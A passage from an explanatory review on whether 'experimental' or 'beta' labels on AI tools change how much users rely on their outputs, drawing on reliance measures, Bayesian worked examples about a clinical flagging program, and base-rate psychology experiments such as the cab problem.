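# Does labelling an AI system as experimental change how much users weigh its outputs against contrary evidence?

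## What the labels say and how reliance is measured

Many AI systems carry labels such as "experimental", "beta", "prototype" or "not yet validated". Developers use these labels to invite feedback, to ask for patience with faults and sometimes to satisfy a regulator. The output of an unproven system is usually weaker evidence than the output of a proven one, so users have more reason to trust contrary evidence over it. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction have produced a good deal of evidence relevant to whether people do this, though few of them tested the word "experimental" itself.

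Suppose a clinic is trying out a program, labelled "experimental" on the screen, that reads routine blood tests and flags patients who may have a rare disease. The program flags a patient, and the doctor knows that only about one patient in 2,000 has the disease. That figure is the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant group before anyone looks at the particular case. It counts against the flag even if the program is excellent, because a small error rate among thousands of healthy patients produces many false flags. The label gives her a different reason for caution, since it concerns how often the program errs. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a base rate with new evidence, accounts for both. She can go wrong by ignoring the base rate, ignoring the label, or treating the label as evidence that the patient is healthy.

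### Status labels, general warnings and accuracy disclosures

A status label is a notice that a system is unfinished or unproven. *Phase banner*, a page of the British government's design rules, requires new online services to display an "alpha" or "beta" tag until they pass an assessment, with wording such as "This is a new service. We're still working on ways to improve it." The banner appears on every page because it concerns the whole service. It contains no error rate, and users cannot tell from it whether to expect slow pages or wrong answers.

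American rules require a more explicit label on unproven medical tests. A diagnostic test shipped for clinical investigation must carry the words "For Investigational Use Only. The performance characteristics of this product have not been established", according to the US Food and Drug Administration's inspection guidance, *bioresearch monitoring inspections in vitro diagnostics devices*. The federal regulation on investigational devices, in the eCFR (the online code of US regulations), also forbids labelling that presents such a device as safe or effective for the use under study. Someone who reads "beta", by contrast, may learn only that the product is new, which can suggest that it is better. The British team behind the beta banner wrote in *Why and how we're explaining 'beta' to users* (2014) that a beta may improve on the service it will replace.

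The same team tested its banner on users. Most had not noticed the explanation, very few of those who had noticed it knew what it meant, and none said that the word put them off. These were web services for tasks such as renewing a vehicle's tax disc, with no AI involved, and users could doubt what a service told them without being put off using it. Still, if a later experiment finds that a label has no effect on people's decisions, one simple explanation is that they didn't notice or understand it.

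A general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is a notice that the system can be wrong, without any indication of how often or where. Many people seem to know this already. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and reacted better to guidance on checking results. A general warning adds little information for someone who already expects errors, although it may still work as a reminder at the right moment.

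An accuracy disclosure states how often the system is right or wrong, usually as a percentage. Microsoft's guidance for product teams lists disclaimers as one way to give users a realistic picture of a system, and it includes the types and frequency of the system's mistakes among the limitations users should know about. Only an accuracy disclosure gives the doctor a number she can compare with the one in 2,000. With a status label she has to estimate the number herself, and two sensible doctors could make very different estimates.

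Real notices can combine these kinds of label. "Experimental: answers may be inaccurate" is both a status label and a general warning, so an experiment that compares it with a blank screen cannot show which part caused any effect. Labels that only identify a text or image as AI-made, such as those used to meet the requirement in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act that AI-generated content be identifiable, fall outside the question. People who have deliberately opened an AI tool already know that its output is AI-made, and they learn nothing from the label about how reliable that tool is compared with others.

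### What counts as contrary evidence

Contrary evidence is anything available to the user that points against the AI's output. It can be a base rate or data the user can see, such as a scan that looks normal to the doctor. It can also be the user's own judgement, whether or not she can explain it. Most experiments on advice use this form, because they ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. The tool's past errors count too, but they are evidence about the tool rather than the patient, so they overlap with the label. Someone who has watched a program fail five times this week knows more about its reliability than she could learn from the word "experimental", so the label should add little.

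The distinction affects what an experiment can show. If participants have only a hunch to weigh against the AI's output, a label may have no effect because they have no better evidence to rely on. A base rate or a visible measurement gives the researcher a firmer standard, because the researcher can then work out roughly how far a reasonable person would have changed their answer.

### Weight of advice

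Reliance, as researchers on advice use the word, is the effect of the AI's output on what the user decides. What the user says about trusting the system is a separate thing. For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first guesses 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, because she moved half the distance to the advice. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it fully, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

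To measure reliance, Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had 87 students in Osaka read 30 news articles each and estimate how much of each article a human had written. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from a fellow student, and answered again. On average, they gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and fellow students' advice a weight of 0.326. Yet the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate on average, at 0.721 and 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experiment did not vary a status label, and the advice differed between the groups, but the result suggests that people's beliefs about a source can substantially change how much weight they give its advice, even when average quality hardly differs.

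When Fu and Hanaki ran the ChatGPT condition again in 2025, with new students and an earlier questionnaire, the average was 0.505. An experiment on labels therefore needs its own unlabelled group, tested at the same time, rather than a figure from an older study.

The weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and Fu and Hanaki had to drop 116 of their 2,610 observations for this reason. An average can also hide different patterns. A mean of 0.5 could come from everybody moving halfway to the advice, or from half the people adopting it and the other half ignoring it. Similarly, a lower average under a label could mean that more users dismissed the tool altogether, or that all of them gave its advice slightly less weight. Fu and Hanaki separated whether students used the advice at all from how much weight they then gave it. A wide gap between the advice and the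 first estimate made students more likely to use the advice, but they gave it less weight when they did.

The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the user was right to revise their estimate. A weight of 0.5 means the user gave the advice and their first estimate equal weight, which is right only if the two are equally reliable.

### Right advice and wrong advice

Many decisions, such as whether to order a follow-up test, have no intermediate option, so researchers count how often users switch to the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the user changed to the AI's answer. Some studies instead report how often final decisions match the AI's. This measure is looser because it also counts users who would have given the same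 answer without help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance from the outcome when the user's first decision and the AI's advice agree.

Where they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and four outcomes are possible.

| User's first decision | AI's advice | What the user does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her decision | Correct self-reliance |
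| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her decision | Under-reliance |

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Studies differ in exactly what they count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used a broad definition, which includes users who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong when the AI was also wrong. Another ten used the narrower scheme in the table, which leaves these users out. Overreliance rates from two studies may therefore have different denominators, so it's unsafe to compare them directly.

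Studies need to score reliance on right and wrong advice separately, as an invented example shows. An AI advises users on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 80. Without a label, users follow 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so they make 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. A label that lowers both rates by 15 percentage points, to 75% and 45%, reduces correct decisions to 60 + 11 = 71. A researcher who looked only at the wrong advice would correctly report that the label cut overreliance by a quarter, but would miss the nine additional mistakes. The users have become warier without getting better at telling good advice from bad. If the label had lowered only the rate at which they followed wrong advice, they would have made 83 correct decisions.

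Being warier of all an AI's outputs can sometimes improve decisions. If the same AI were right only 40 times in 100, the same drop of 15 points would raise correct decisions from 60 to 63. A tool that really is experimental may be that inaccurate, and then a label that makes people rely on it less overall helps them.

How often people follow an AI overall shows very little about whether they follow it at the right times. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

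A combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper therefore does not conclude that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Results on labels need similar caution, because a label that makes users warier may also lead them to reject correct advice. Studies can easily miss this effect. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure and only eight reported under-reliance.

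A fixed label looks the same on every output, so it cannot by itself show a user which outputs are wrong. It can help her tell right outputs from wrong ones only by directing her attention to something that varies from case to case, such as the patient's scan or the fact that the system has flagged a rare disease. A sign that the label does this would be that it reduces reliance most where the contrary evidence is strongest.

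All these counts also rely on hindsight, so a user who reasons well and follows advice that was probably right can still be counted as wrong if the advice turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. It attributes part of their shortfall to following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest to misjudging which cases to follow it on. A status label could plausibly reduce the first part without changing the second.

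### Doubting, checking and relying

Self-reported reliance is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The same caution applies to the survey by Kelley and colleagues, which did not observe whether people checked AI output. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they do so at least some of the time.

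*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews what people do when an AI system gives them plausible but false information. It makes a more useful division, between skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and the review separates attempted from successful verification because a person can check and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision. None of these guarantees the next. The doctor may suspect the flag is wrong, have no time to look further and act on it anyway. She may also reject it without having found anything wrong.

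Most research measures only the last step in this sequence, reliance. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, ten examine only reliance, six also examine verification, two also examine skepticism, and none examines all three. Researchers often designed their interventions to raise doubt or prompt checking, then inferred from the final decisions whether that had happened. When such an intervention fails, the reader usually can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing wrong.

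Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of the particular false claims they then read. A company that asked its users only whether a label had made them more cautious could therefore conclude that it worked, even if false outputs still influenced them as much as before.

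None of the 18 studies varied a status label. The general warning is the closest thing they tested. A direct test would need at least four groups, one for each combination of label or no label and contrary evidence or none, because a conflict with what the user already knows can raise doubt on its own. It would also need to include both correct and incorrect advice, and record whether participants noticed the label.

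## How much a label should change a judgement

Bayes' rule shows how much less weight a labelled tool's output deserves, provided the user can put a number on her doubts about the tool. The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that a patient has it divided by the probability that the patient doesn't, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is:

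posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds also take the tool's output into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable that output is if the patient has the disease as if the patient doesn't. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* explains how doctors use the same formula to interpret laboratory tests. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adopts it as the standard for how people should revise their beliefs when they work with AI, but notes that people have departed from it in decades of research.

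### A flag from a tool that may be guessing

Suppose the clinic's program now looks for a less rare disease, which 2% of patients have. (For comparison, *Likelihood ratios*, a clinical guide, reports that about 2.5% of south Indians over 40 have one common form of glaucoma.) The program flags 90% of the patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, so its likelihood ratio is 90/10 = 9. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. After a flag they become 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 15.5%. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill and the program flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so 18 of the 116 flagged patients are ill, which is again about 15.5%.

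Now suppose the program is labelled "experimental", and the doctor concludes from the label that there is a 50% chance the program is only guessing, and so flags half of all patients at random. An ill patient's chance of a flag is then the average of 90% and 50%, which is 70%, and a healthy patient's is the average of 10% and 50%, which is 30%. The program is now as informative to her as one that is right 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 70/30 = 2.33, and the probability of disease after a flag falls to about 4.5%. According to *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* (Liang, 2025), standard theory recommends this kind of averaging for any source whose accuracy might be high or low, but participants in Liang's experiment reacted to such sources less than the theory recommends.

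The probability is 15.5% if the program works and 2% if it is guessing, but these two cases are not equally likely after a flag. A working program would flag only 11.6% of patients and a guessing one would flag 50%, so a flag raises the chance that the program is guessing from 50% to 81%. Weighting the two probabilities by 19% and 81% gives 4.5% again. A simple average would give 8.8%, which is too high because it ignores the flag's evidence about the program.

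*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two formal models of testimony that share this feature. In both, an unexpected claim lowers the credibility of its source, and that credibility limits how much the claim should change anyone's mind. The 4.5% figure already includes this loss of credibility. A doctor who then lowered it further because the flag seemed implausible would count the same doubt twice.

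### A user who ignores the base rate

A second doctor ignores the base rate and treats the disease as equally likely to be present or absent. Without the label, he puts the probability of disease after a flag at 90%. With the label, which he believes fully, he puts it at 70%. His first answer is 5.8 times the correct probability for that case, and his second is more than 15 times the correct one.

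His estimate is now about 65 percentage points too high, down from 74, but his odds are still too high by a factor of 49, entirely because he left out the base rate. He used the label correctly, but it could not correct this mistake, because a label affects the likelihood ratio and contains no information about how common the disease is.

The second doctor's answer fell by 20 points, whereas the correct answer fell by 11. In an experiment, a researcher who measured only the fall in his answer might conclude that the label had made him give more weight to the contrary evidence, even though he still gave the base rate no weight.

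Discounting a tool's output should move the answer towards the base rate but not past it. If the doctor were certain that the program was guessing, a flag would have no diagnostic value (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the probability would stay at 2%. It could fall below 2% only if the program were more likely to flag a healthy patient than an ill one. Collins and colleagues call such a source "anti-reliable", and give the example of a used-car dealer who praises one vehicle and so convinces people that the other is better. The word "experimental" gives no reason to think a program is anti-reliable, so the label isn't evidence that a flagged patient is healthy.

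The label should make the doctor less reassured when the program doesn't flag a patient, as well as less alarmed when it does. Without a flag, the probability of disease is about 0.2% if the program certainly works and 0.9% if there is a 50% chance that it is guessing.

### How far to discount

The 50% in the example was an assumption, since a status label contains no number. In principle, the doctor can calculate one by applying Bayes' rule to the label. Suppose one in five new programs only guesses, and developers label all of these and a quarter of the programs that work. The label is then four times as common on guessing programs as on working ones, so it raises the odds that a program is guessing from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. A program without the label must be a working one, so the right answer after it flags a case is 15.5%. If developers instead label every program, the label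 carries no information, so the chance of guessing stays at one in five and the right answer after a flag is 8.5%.

How much a label should count therefore depends on how developers use labels, which most users have little way of knowing. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two strategies for people who cannot find out how reliable a source is. They can judge the source by how plausible its claims are, or assume that it is moderately reliable, for instance right 66% of the time. Under that assumption, the probability after a flag would be 3.8%. A doctor who already assumed this about every unfamiliar program would have little reason to discount a program's output further because of the label.

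The doctor can soon learn more from using the program than from its label. Suppose it has flagged one of the first ten patients. A working program is about 39 times as likely as a guessing one to produce that record, so the chance that it is guessing falls from 50% to 2.5%, and the probability that the flagged patient is ill rises to about 15%. The doctor can work this out before she learns whether the flag was correct.

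A faulty program is this easy to spot only because the example assumes that it flags half of all patients. If it flagged a random 11.6% of them, it would look just like a working one until the diagnoses came in. A flag would then not be evidence about the program, and the shortcut answer of 8.8% would be right. Two doctors could agree that there is a 50% chance the program is useless and still disagree about what a flag means, because they imagine different faults.

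### False alarms and misses

Users also can't tell from most status labels whether to expect false alarms or missed cases. The discounted program in the example has more of both, and the table lists them separately.

| Program | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability after a flag | Probability without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to work | 90% | 10% | 9 | 15.5% | 0.2% |
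| More misses | 70% | 10% | 7 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| More false alarms | 90% | 30% | 3 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| More of both | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 4.5% | 0.9% |

Extra false alarms mainly make a program's flags less reliable, while extra misses mainly make its clear results less reliable. If the doctor knew that the program was unfinished only in that it missed some cases, she should take its flags almost as seriously as before and be more careful with the patients it had cleared. Reducing her trust in every result by the same amount would be wrong for both groups of patients.

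Real systems can be lopsided in this way. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP means data-generating process), used an AI that judged from photographs whether people were over or under 21. It was right about 76% of the time overall, but it recognised 82.5% of those over 21 and only 70% of those under. Its two answers therefore differed in strength as evidence, with "over 21" having a likelihood ratio of 2.75 in favour of the person being over 21 and "under 21" a ratio of 4 in favour of the person being under 21. Even an accuracy disclosure can hide this difference if it gives only the overall figure.

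### Fresh evidence or a final answer

So far the program's output has been fresh evidence, and the doctor has combined it with the base rate herself. Some outputs already include a base rate. Suppose the screen shows "90% likely" instead of a flag. If the developers trained the program on cases in which half the patients were ill, and never adjusted it, the 90% assumes a base rate of 50%. The doctor needs to replace that with her clinic's 2%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 9 to 49, or a probability of 15.5%. But if the developers have already adjusted the program to her clinic's base rate, 90% is the final answer, and applying the base rate again would wrongly reduce it to 15.5%.

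Counting the base rate twice can produce absurd results. If a correctly adjusted program showed 15.5% and the doctor applied the 2% base rate again, she would arrive at about 0.4% and conclude that a patient the program had flagged was less likely to be ill than the average patient.

The problem arises because a test's likelihood ratio stays largely the same from one clinic to another, while the share of its positive results that are correct changes with the base rate. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, makes this point. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic program trained in one country and used in another, where it may predict too many or too few cases until somebody corrects its outputs. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) corrected outputs using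 estimates of the local base rate and obtained better decisions across 30 medical classification tasks. Users can't tell from the word "experimental" whether the developers have made this correction.

A label can also affect whether a doctor should use the base rate when the program gives a final answer. If she fully trusts an adjusted output of 90%, she should not apply the 2% base rate, because the program has already used it. But if the label makes her doubt the program, she needs the base rate again, since 2% is the best estimate if the output is worthless. Her answer should then lie between 2% and 90%, depending on how likely she thinks a faulty program is to show such a high figure.

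An AI's output can also overlap with evidence the user has already seen. *Did You See What I Saw?*, a study of company earnings forecasts, makes the general point that other people's forecasts add little when everyone has the same information but a good deal when they don't. Kovach and colleagues' participants saw the same photographs as the AI. The researchers told half of them how often the AI was right for each age group, but those rates are enough for an exact Bayesian answer only if the AI's errors are independent of what the participant noticed in the photograph. To say exactly how far a label should move people, an experimenter has to supply the error rates and make sure the AI's output doesn't overlap with the contrary evidence.

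### When discounting does harm

Discounting a good tool does harm when it changes what the user does. Suppose the doctor orders a follow-up test whenever the probability of disease is above 10%, so she will accept nine unnecessary tests to find one case. If the program works and she trusts it, she tests the 116 patients it flags out of every 1,000. She finds 18 cases and orders 98 unnecessary tests, fewer than the 162 she would accept to find that many cases. If the label lowers her estimate of a flagged patient's probability of disease to 4.5%, she tests nobody and misses all 18 cases.

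If the program really is guessing, the same caution helps her. The program would flag 500 patients, of whom 10 are ill, so following up every flag would mean 490 unnecessary tests, when finding 10 cases justifies only 90. Following up the flags is worthwhile as long as the chance that the program is guessing is below about 14%. A label should therefore leave her decision unchanged if it justifies putting that chance at 10%, but reverse it if it justifies 20%, and "experimental" could mean either. The effect also depends on her threshold for testing. If she tested everyone whose chance of being ill was above 3%, or only those above 20%, even a 50% chance that the program is guessing should not change whom she tests.

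Heavy discounting is hardest to justify when the tool is more accurate than the judgement that would replace it. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 62% of the time before they saw the AI's recommendation and 66% afterwards. The AI was right 76% of the time, so they would have done better on average by copying it.

A doctor with doubts about the program can also look for more evidence before she decides. Suppose she has a second test that has the same error rates as the working program but errs independently of it. A positive result would raise her discounted estimate of 4.5% to 30%, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.5%. If the test is cheap, she can give the flag less weight because of the label and still follow it up.

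## Psychology experiments on unreliable sources and base rates

Few people do the calculations in the previous section, and psychologists have spent half a century studying what they do instead. None of the experiments described here put a status label on an AI system, so they can only suggest how a label might work. The best-known experiment on base rates is about a statement from a fallible witness, which is the nearest equivalent to a flag from a fallible program.

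### The cab problem

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised the cab problem in the early 1970s. In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says the cab was green. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that he identifies each colour correctly about 80% of the time. Participants are asked how likely it is that the cab was green.

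The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, or a probability of 41%. The cab was more likely to be blue, even though the witness is usually right.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (1977, published as a journal article in 1980), Bar-Hillel gave this problem to 52 people. Their median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no allowance for the base rate. Exactly 36% of participants gave that answer, and only about 10% came close to 41%. Two other studies brought the total to 147 people, and the median and most common answer were still 80%. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since most of Bar-Hillel's participants were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered the questions during their entrance exams.

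The variations on the problem are more relevant to labels than the original because some of them lowered the witness's accuracy to 60% or 50%. The most common answer fell to match, so people did respond to information about the source's reliability. But a witness who is right half the time provides no information, so the correct answer with the original base rate was 15%, and people typically said 50%. They made the same mistake as the second doctor in the previous section, who believed the label but ignored the base rate. If users treat AI tools in this way, a label that convinced them a program was worthless would still leave them thinking that a flagged patient had a 50% chance of having a very rare disease.

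Kahneman and Tversky also tried a version without numbers, in which most of the city's cabs were blue and the witness was "sometimes, but rarely, mistaken". This is close to a general warning, and participants' answers still followed the witness. None of the variations left out any mention of the witness's mistakes, so they don't show whether this warning lowered anyone's estimate.

### Why people leave out the base rate

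One possible explanation is that people know the base rate matters but can't do the arithmetic. Don Lyon and Paul Slovic tested this in 1976 by asking participants which information was relevant and giving them an argument for each answer. Half chose the argument that only the witness's accuracy mattered, although the options included the correct argument, that the base rate mattered too.

Bar-Hillel concluded that people rank information by how relevant it seems, ignore the less relevant items, and combine two items only when they seem equally relevant. A witness's statement seems more relevant than the proportion of green cabs in the city because it is about the specific cab in the accident. To test this explanation, she wrote problems with the same numbers but different stories. In one, the base rate described the history of a particular motor, which made it seem more relevant. In another,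 the evidence about the case was a coincidental detail, which made that evidence seem less relevant.

| Problem | Base rate | Evidence about the case | People | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | 15% of cabs are green | A witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was green | 52 | 80% | 41% |
| Motor | One of two motors caused 15% of past breakdowns | A device that is right 80% of the time points to that motor | 39 | 40% | 41% |
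| Intercom | 15% of cabs are green | The victim heard an intercom, which 80% of green cabs and 20% of blue cabs have | 35 | 48% | 41% |

Making the base rate seem relevant helps, but not dependably. The medians for the motor and intercom problems look accurate, but they make the theory seem better supported than it is. Across seven versions of these two problems, with different stories, the median ranged from 38% to 75%. The overall median was 60%, and the most common answer was still 80%, given by 44 of 220 people.

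On this account, relevance is separate from accuracy, and people may give more weight to a worthless item about the case than to a highly informative statistic. A label that only lowers a doctor's opinion of a program's accuracy would then not be enough to make her use the base rate, because the program's flag would still be the only information about this particular patient. Describing the base rate as a fact about the patient, for example by telling her how many people of his age and with his symptoms have the disease, might do more than the label. None of these experiments tested this on an AI tool, so it is a prediction from the theory.

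Ignoring the base rate can also make people too cautious. In another of Bar-Hillel's problems, eight of ten urns contained mostly blue beads and the other two mostly red, with the majority colour making up 75% of the beads in each. Someone picked an urn at random and drew three blue beads and one red. The probability that the urn was mostly blue is 97%, but the most common answer was 75%, as it was in a separate group told there were five mostly blue urns instead of eight. The base rate supported the evidence here, so people who ignored it gave too low a probability. Someone who ignores base rates may likewise rely too little on an AI that reports something common, and labelling the AI as experimental could make her rely on it even less.

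### A second source of evidence

People were better at combining two sources when both were witnesses. Bar-Hillel gave 27 people a version of the cab problem in which a witness with 80% accuracy said the cab was green and another, with 70% accuracy, said it was blue. Fourteen put the chance that the cab was green at 55%, and all but one of the rest answered between 50% and 60%. 55% is the average of the 80% chance suggested by the first witness alone and the 30% suggested by the second. The correct answer is about 23%, or 63% for someone who ignores the base rate.

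These participants took both witnesses into account, although they gave too little extra weight to the more accurate one. A label on an AI tool may therefore matter more when the contrary evidence is another test or a colleague's opinion than when it is a base rate. In the first case, the user can compare two sources of the same kind, one of which carries a warning.

Averaging can make people less confident when a second source agrees with the first. In another version, both witnesses said the cab was green, and 24 of 29 people answered 75%. People typically answered 80% when they heard only the better witness, even though a second independent witness who agrees should make green more likely. Similarly, a doctor who already has a positive result from a good test might become less confident when an experimental program also gives a positive result.

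A commentary from New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes a related finding called the faint praise effect, in which weak evidence for a view can push people towards the opposite view. In its example, a job reference mentions only the applicant's great taste in ties. A reader has some reason to count this against the applicant, because the referee chose what to mention and presumably had nothing better to offer. A program's flag on a patient is not selected from a range of possible evidence in this way, so it would be a mistake to treat a flag from a labelled program as evidence against what it indicates. In an experiment, this mistake would produce a weight of advice below zero.

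### Strength and weight

The cab experiments suggest that people pay attention to a source's reliability, at least when they are given a figure for it. In *The weighing of evidence and the determinants of confidence*, however, Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed that people respond mainly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme or striking it is, and make too little allowance for its weight, meaning how much credence it deserves. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the credibility of the writer.

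Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and the question is whether that side is heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 60/40 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in 17 tosses both give a difference of three, which raises the odds from even to about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. But three out of three looks much more striking than ten out of 17, so someone who judges by strength will be more confident after the first result.

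Griffin and Tversky found this pattern in problems about random samples. According to Tversky's annual research report, *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), people overestimated the probability of a hypothesis when the sample was small and lopsided, and underestimated it when the sample was large and only slightly uneven. The pattern also appeared outside games of chance. In one study, participants predicted how they and someone they had met briefly would each play a series of cooperation games. They were clearly overconfident in their predictions about the other person and slightly underconfident in those about themselves.

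For an AI tool, a risk score of 97% or a fluent, detailed explanation would be the strength of the evidence, and the label would be information about its weight. The theory predicts that users will discount a tool labelled experimental too little when its output is striking, and will doubt a modest result from a thoroughly tested tool too much. An experiment could check this by separately varying the label and how extreme the output is. A study that used only mild outputs might make the label seem more effective than it is.

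However, the evidence for applying the theory to labels is indirect. The experiments with random samples varied weight by changing the sample size. Griffin and Tversky used the writer's credibility as an illustration but did not test it there. Antoniou and colleagues also revisited the main finding in *Subjective Bayesian beliefs* (2015), with mixed results. They found that people's risk aversion significantly affects what researchers conclude about departures from Bayes' rule. This is a problem for any study that infers beliefs from bets, because a cautious person may bet as though she were less sure than she is.

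The apparent conflict with the cab problem may come from the form of the information. An accuracy of 80% is already a probability, so people can give it as their answer, but they can't do this with a sample size or a writer's reputation. Tversky reports evidence that people give more weight to information expressed on the same scale as the answer. Participants predicted the market value of 12 companies from the previous year's value in dollars and a ranking by profit. Those who answered in dollars gave the previous year's value twice as much relative weight as those who answered with a rank.

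If this also holds for judgements about AI, an accuracy disclosure should affect a user's probability estimate more than a status label does, because "experimental" isn't on a numerical scale. The cab problem without numbers is some evidence against this, since describing the witness's accuracy in words made no obvious difference. Being on the right scale is clearly not enough, since the base rate in the original problem was also a percentage.

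### Treating doubtful reports as true

A user can also accept that a tool is unreliable and then forget this at the next step. In the early 1970s, psychologists studied this in experiments on multi-stage inference, asking participants to judge whether a report was true and then what the reported fact implied. Participants often treated unreliable reports as reliable. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) called one form of this the best-guess strategy, in which a person decides what is most likely at the first stage and then reasons as though it were certain.

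A doctor who reads a program's "experimental" label, decides that its report is probably right and then reasons as if it were certain can overstate the evidence more than fourfold. Suppose that 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it have an abnormal marker in their blood, and that a program testing for the marker is right 70% of the time, whether or not the marker is present. If the doctor treats a report of the marker as certain, its likelihood ratio is 9. When the program's errors are included, an ill patient's chance of such a report is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% and a healthy patient's is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 34%, so the correct likelihood ratio is only about 1.9.

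The strategy suggests that a label matters only if it changes the user's best guess. If a label lowered the doctor's confidence in the report from 90% to 70%, her reasoning would not change, because the report would still be her best guess. If it lowered her confidence to 40%, she would reason as though the marker were absent. An average across many users would hide this pattern, as the first section noted about the weight of advice. The strategy also implies that users who base further reasoning on a tool's output, such as a lawyer drafting an argument from a summary, need a reminder at that later step as well as on the first screen.

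Anchoring is a different problem because it can influence people who are trying to resist it. People's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have recently seen, even an irrelevant one. Wilson and colleagues (1996) warned some participants that such a number could influence their answers, but it still did. A doctor who has seen a program's estimate of "90% likely" may therefore give a higher estimate than she otherwise would, even after deciding to disregard the program.

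The anchoring experiments are a rough guide to status labels, for two reasons. The warning in those experiments was about a tendency in the participants' own thinking, whereas a label is about the source. The numbers were also irrelevant to the question, so any movement towards them was an error. An experimental program's estimate usually contains some information, so moving part of the way towards it may be right. A researcher could separate anchoring from reasonable use of advice by telling one group that their advice was a random number and measuring how far they still moved towards it.

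Information can also keep influencing people after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned flammable materials in a closet. A later message said the closet had been empty. Many participants still drew on the flammable materials when they explained the fire, partly because the correction left them without another cause.

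A label is a weaker signal than a correction because it means only that an output might be wrong. If people can't fully discard a claim they know to be false, they are unlikely to discount a merely doubtful one by the right amount. However, users usually see a label before the output, and they may find it easier to discount a claim as they read it than to remove it from an explanation they have already formed. The experiment by Spearing and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, gives little support to this possibility, because its warning did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. The role of the missing cause suggests that it would be more practical to give users a plausible alternative explanation along with the label, such as the most common harmless reason for a flag.

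### Objections to the idea that people ignore base rates

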